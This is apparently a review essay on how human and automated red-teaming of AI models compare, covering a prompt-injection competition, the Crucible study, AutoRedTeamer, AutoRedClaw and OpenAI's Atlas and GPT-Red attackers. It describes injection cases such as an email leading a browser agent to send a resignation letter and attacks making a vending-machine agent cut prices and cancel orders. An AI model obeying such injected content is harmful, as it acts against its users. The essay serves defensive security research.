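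Average success rates can be misleading, as the competition's figures show. One challenge tested Spotlighting, a defence that uses special markers to help the model tell trusted text from untrusted text. With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the target, 28.8% of submissions succeeded without the defence and 43.7% with it. The increase is probably because the two challenges drew different people or because participants had learned from earlier attempts, rather than because Spotlighting made the model easier to attack.

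The competition also imitated real attacks imperfectly. Participants lost points for every token, which encouraged unusually short text. They could also see reasoning that a real attacker normally could not. Some of the search attack's text was quite realistic. For example, one successful injection presented deleting a file as a routine step required by company policy.

The prize money comes to $500 per challenge, and participants broke every challenge. That figure excludes the time spent by hundreds of people, most of whom won nothing, and the cost of running the agents.

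These results provide little evidence about trained attackers. The researchers also used GRPO to train an attacker, which succeeded every time against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and 98% of the time against another called RPO. But they used it on four defences that were not in the competition, so they did not test any defence against both the trained attacker and the crowd.

### Who chooses to automate

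In a larger collection of attacks, people who used automation did better than those who did not. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025), in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges. The attempts came from Crucible, a public site run by their company, Dreadnode, where users try to make a language model reveal a secret or break another rule. Users could type their attempts into a chat window or write a program to send them.

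The table treats each user's work on one challenge as a pair. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Approach | Pairs | Solved (%) | Average attempts | Attempts per solved challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual only | About 6,280 | 47.6 | 8.0 | About 17 |
| Some automation | 347 | 69.5 | 472.5 | About 680 |

Mulla and colleagues describe their average attempt counts as per session, but the averages match the total of 214,271 only if they are per pair. They also describe automation's share as 5.2% of users in one place and 5.2% of attacks in another, but the figure matches the share of pairs.

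Users who automated their attacks therefore solved more challenges but needed about forty times as many attempts for each one. They made roughly three-quarters of all attempts on the site. The extra attempts matter little if each costs a fraction of a cent, but limiting queries or watching for repeated attacks would remove much of automation's advantage.

Automated attacks had a higher success rate than manual ones on 25 of the 30 challenges. According to Mulla and colleagues, automation did best on tasks that required systematic exploration or pattern matching, while people sometimes did better on tasks that required creative reasoning. In one challenge, a chatbot had access to a film database with a hidden table. An automated session failed 613 times and then succeeded with a slightly misspelt table name. In another, a person got the secret in twelve attempts by presenting it as the answer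 to a riddle. These examples fit the distinction, but it is hard to test because on several challenges only a handful of users automated their attacks.

Users chose their own method, which creates a selection effect. Someone who can solve a challenge by hand in five minutes has no reason to write a program, so quick solutions mostly count as manual. This helps explain why the median successful attack took 1.5 minutes when manual and 11.6 minutes when automated. Users turn to automation mainly when a challenge is hard and they are determined to solve it, and those who do are probably more skilled than the average user. A casual visitor who tries three times and leaves counts as a manual failure.

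Mulla and colleagues had to infer automation from behaviour, which further weakens the comparison between human and automated attackers. Their first set of rules labelled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so the categories partly measure persistence. A separate classifier and two language models then examined less obvious cases. The categories are also uncertain, since Claude 3.7 identified 580 automated sessions and GPT-4o identified 881.

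Mulla and colleagues recommend that people come up with promising attacks and then use programs to try many variations. This is sensible, but the success rates they report do not directly support it. Users who relied only on automation solved 76.9% of their challenges, while those who also made manual attempts solved 63.1%. The mixed group may have faced harder challenges, or started by hand and automated only after failing. An experiment that randomly assigned people to each method could separate the effect of the method from differences between the people who choose it.

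### Attacks of human and machine origin

*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this selection effect by giving one program different libraries of attacks. The system is prompted rather than trained, and it attacks chat models that don't use retrieval. It chooses attacks from its library, combines them, and records which combinations work. Another part reads recent research papers and turns their methods into new attacks, which join the library only after passing a trial.

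The library starts with four attacks designed by people, and the system adds eight of its own. Zhou and colleagues tested three versions on Llama-3.1-70B, using 240 harmful requests from HarmBench.

| Library | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|
| Human attacks only | 75 |
| Machine-proposed attacks only | 78 |
| Both | 82 |

(The paper's text gives 86% for the mixed library, but both of its results tables give 82%.)

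The three-point gap between the human and machine libraries is about seven requests, which could easily be chance. The mixed library's lead over the human one is about seventeen requests, which is somewhat stronger evidence that the machine's attacks add something. But the mixed library is three times as large as the human one, and adding four more human attacks might have helped as much.

The human and machine attacks also have overlapping origins. For PAIR, one of the four "human" attacks, people designed the procedure but a language model writes the text. Many of the machine's proposals adapt methods researchers had already published. The experiment therefore shows that a program can use human research to extend a library, but it doesn't show that a program can match people without their ideas.

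AutoRedTeamer also shows why comparisons of model calls should include preparation. On Llama-3.1-70B, it makes about 14 calls per test case, after 82 calls to build its library. Another method, AutoDAN-Turbo, makes only about 8 calls per test case but first needs about 60,000 to develop its strategies. For the 240 requests, AutoRedTeamer makes roughly 3,400 calls in total and AutoDAN-Turbo roughly 62,000. AutoDAN-Turbo would need fewer calls overall only after about 10,000 test cases.

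### Ten cents per successful sample

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRedClaw*, give a price in dollars. Their system tests personal assistants such as OpenClaw, which keep instructions, memories and reusable skills in files between sessions. An attacker who can change those files can affect many later tasks. AutoRedClaw uses a prompted model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to write complete test cases:

1. The model writes an ordinary user task and an attack, following an assigned type of harm, technique and target file.
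2. It creates the files, web pages and simulated applications that the task needs.
3. A program checks that the agent would encounter the attack during the task and that the harmful outcome is not already present.
4. An agent attempts the task, and the case counts as successful if the attack works.

Half of the approach tests whether outside content can plant malicious instructions in the assistant's files, and the other half tests whether instructions already planted there cause harm. After 1,500 samples, 20.1% of the planting cases and 46.1% of the already-planted cases had succeeded. Each successful sample cost at most $0.10 to generate. By comparison, the SafeSearch benchmark of Dong and colleagues needed nearly nine drafts for each finished case.

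To vary its attacks, the system also keeps a count of the combinations of harm type and technique already covered and a summary of recurring wording and scenarios, and prompts the model to avoid both. Nine types of harm and twelve techniques give 108 combinations. Within the first 500 successes, AutoRedClaw covered more than 95 of them in cases with planted instructions and more than 65 in the planting cases. At ten cents per success, 500 successes cost at most $50, or about 50 to 80 cents per combination covered.

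That is very cheap, but two of these combinations might exploit the same weakness, because AutoRedClaw assigns the type of harm and technique before it writes the attack. The price also excludes the work of designing the categories and building the system.

The cost per successful attack also depends on the target. Li, Hu and colleagues selected 330 successful cases for a benchmark and ran them on several assistants and models. The planting cases succeeded again 81.3% of the time on DeepSeek-V4-Pro in OpenClaw, the combination used to find the attacks, but 9.3% of the time on GPT-5.4 in SeClaw, an assistant designed for security. At that second rate, the original ten cents per success would rise to a little over a dollar, though an attacker designed for SeClaw might do better.

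AutoRedClaw's rules make its attacks more realistic than many others. The attacker can act only through outside content, such as an email or web page, and can't pose as the user. The user's task must resemble an ordinary request, and the agent must come across the attack while doing it. However, the cases with planted instructions assume that an earlier attack succeeded, so their higher success rate measures only the second stage of a real attack. The applications are simulated, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote both the users' requests and the attacks.

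### OpenAI's attacker for ChatGPT Atlas

A company can also compare its automated attacker with its own human testers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker trained by reinforcement learning to target Atlas, a browser whose agent can read pages, click and type for the user. OpenAI used it in a loop:

1. The attacker writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
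2. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns its reasoning and actions.
3. The attacker revises the injection, repeats the test several times, and submits a final version.
4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent, giving priority to attacks that currently work.
5. Engineers also use the attacks to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

In one example, the attacker placed an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a resignation letter instead. By December 2025, OpenAI had released a retrained agent to all Atlas users.

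OpenAI also reported attack strategies that had not appeared in its human red-teaming campaign or in outside reports. This is plausible, but the post does not give enough information to judge how much the attacker added. It omits the number of attacks, their success rates, the number of people in the human campaign, and how long they worked. It also does not say what made a strategy new, whether the humans found anything that the attacker missed, or how often the agent failed before and after retraining.

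The attacker could also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot do. This makes it a better tool for finding faults before others do, but a less realistic imitation of a criminal. The comparison with human testers is also uneven unless they had the same access.

Some outside experts doubted that finding more attacks would solve the underlying problem. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, quotes Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security. Eriksen argued that red-teaming can catch obvious failures but does not change what makes these agents vulnerable. He wanted clearer limits on what an agent may do and whose instructions it should follow. George Chalhoub of University College London said that prompt injection removes the boundary between data and instructions. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably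 never be fully solved. These objections apply equally to human and automated red-teaming, since both find individual attacks.

Human testers have also continued to find faults in OpenAI's agents. ITPro's *OpenAI says prompt injection attacks are a serious threat for AI browsers* reports that outside researchers found several serious flaws within days of Atlas's release, including a prompt-injection technique. OpenAI also says that experts at CAISI, a US government centre for AI testing, found two new vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could have let a skilled attacker bypass its protections. The team combined knowledge of AI agents with conventional cybersecurity. An attacker model trained only to write injections might never search for such faults, because its reward covers a narrower set of failures.

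### GPT-Red and the human baseline

OpenAI later published some of the figures missing from the Atlas post, but for a newer attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace and colleagues tested it on a copy of a public competition in which people had written indirect prompt injections. Against GPT-5.1, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human attackers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

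The gap here is much larger than in *The Attacker Moves Second*, and in the opposite direction. GPT-Red is a far stronger attacker than the 2025 search attack, but training may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5, with no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack per scenario. It did better when it could test drafts on the target first, and GPT-Red did better still. Part of GPT-Red's lead over the humans therefore comes from being able to test attacks on the target. The announcement does not include the number of attempts the humans made, so we can't tell from it what people would achieve with the same number of trials.

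Wallace and colleagues also tried GPT-Red on a working system, an AI-run vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red developed attacks on a simulated copy, then used them on the real agent. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, made the agent order an item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order. This is better evidence that the attacks are realistic than a benchmark score, although an outside attacker would not normally have a close copy of the target to practise on.

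The attacks were also useful for training. An early version of GPT-Red learned to imitate the target's own reasoning inside a prompt. These attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 but less than 10% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, a later model trained on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections. These low rates come mostly from attacks related to those in its training, so they are weaker evidence of how it would handle a human attacker who tried a different kind of attack. OpenAI also tested for over-refusal and reported no loss of ordinary abilities, but its announcement gives no refusal rates.

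Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI argue that human red-teaming exercises take too long and produce too few varied examples for training, but they plan to continue them alongside GPT-Red. A few human attacks can still be valuable if they reveal a kind of failure that the automated attacker's training environment does not include.

### Human-written and generated questions

Another experiment with AutoRedTeamer provides the closest comparison of questions rather than injections. Zhou and colleagues gave the system only the names of 314 risk categories, had it write its own test cases, and compared these with AIR-Bench, a human-curated benchmark covering the same categories. Against Llama-3-8B, the generated cases had a success rate of 90%, compared with 21% for AIR-Bench's.

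AutoRedTeamer could revise or replace a case that failed, while AIR-Bench's cases were fixed, so the difference in their success rates does not show that a machine writes better questions. A person allowed to revise the AIR-Bench questions against the same target would also raise their success rate.

The evidence on coverage and realism is more relevant, though limited. Zhou and colleagues plotted the embeddings of successful cases from three categories. AutoRedTeamer's cases were spread about as widely as AIR-Bench's, and they lay closer to AIR-Bench's than PAIR's did. Three categories are a small sample, and texts with distant embeddings can still use the same technique, as RL-Hammer's attacks did. "Human-curated" also doesn't necessarily mean that people wrote every question.

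Researchers could also test whether readers can distinguish new generated attacks from those in older collections of human attacks. One of the best-known collections comes from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* by Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), which Zhou and colleagues cite as an example of large-scale manual testing. But participants in a red-teaming exercise wrote those attacks for the models of 2022, so their style may differ from that of someone attacking a current search agent for personal gain.

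A literature search found no study that tested human-written and machine-generated adversarial questions on the same RAG system. CREST-Search reports a cost of about two cents per successful query with live web search, but it did not include a group of human attackers for comparison.

Realism matters more in RAG because the wording of a question affects which documents the model reads. Suppose a person types a short, badly spelled question, while an attacker model seeks the same answer with a polished paragraph about a fictional researcher. In the earlier notation, if h is the human's query and a the attacker's, the overlap between their search results is

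|R(h, D) ∩ R(a, D)| / k.

If two queries each retrieve five passages and have one in common, the overlap is 0.2. A low overlap across many pairs would mean that the generated queries mostly test parts of the collection that human attackers would not reach by asking in their own words. Failures found there could still matter, but fixing them might do little to protect the system from its actual users.

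A fair comparison would give human testers and the attacker model the same goals, document collection, feedback and total budget, counting the humans' time and the model's training. The model should not receive passages or reasoning hidden from the humans. The comparison should include several testers and several separate training runs, since one run may settle on a single technique just as one person may have a favourite trick. Both sides should also write benign queries. People who know a subject may be better at thinking of legitimate questions that sound dangerous, such as a pharmacist's question about lethal doses, and an attacker model could then produce many variations of them.
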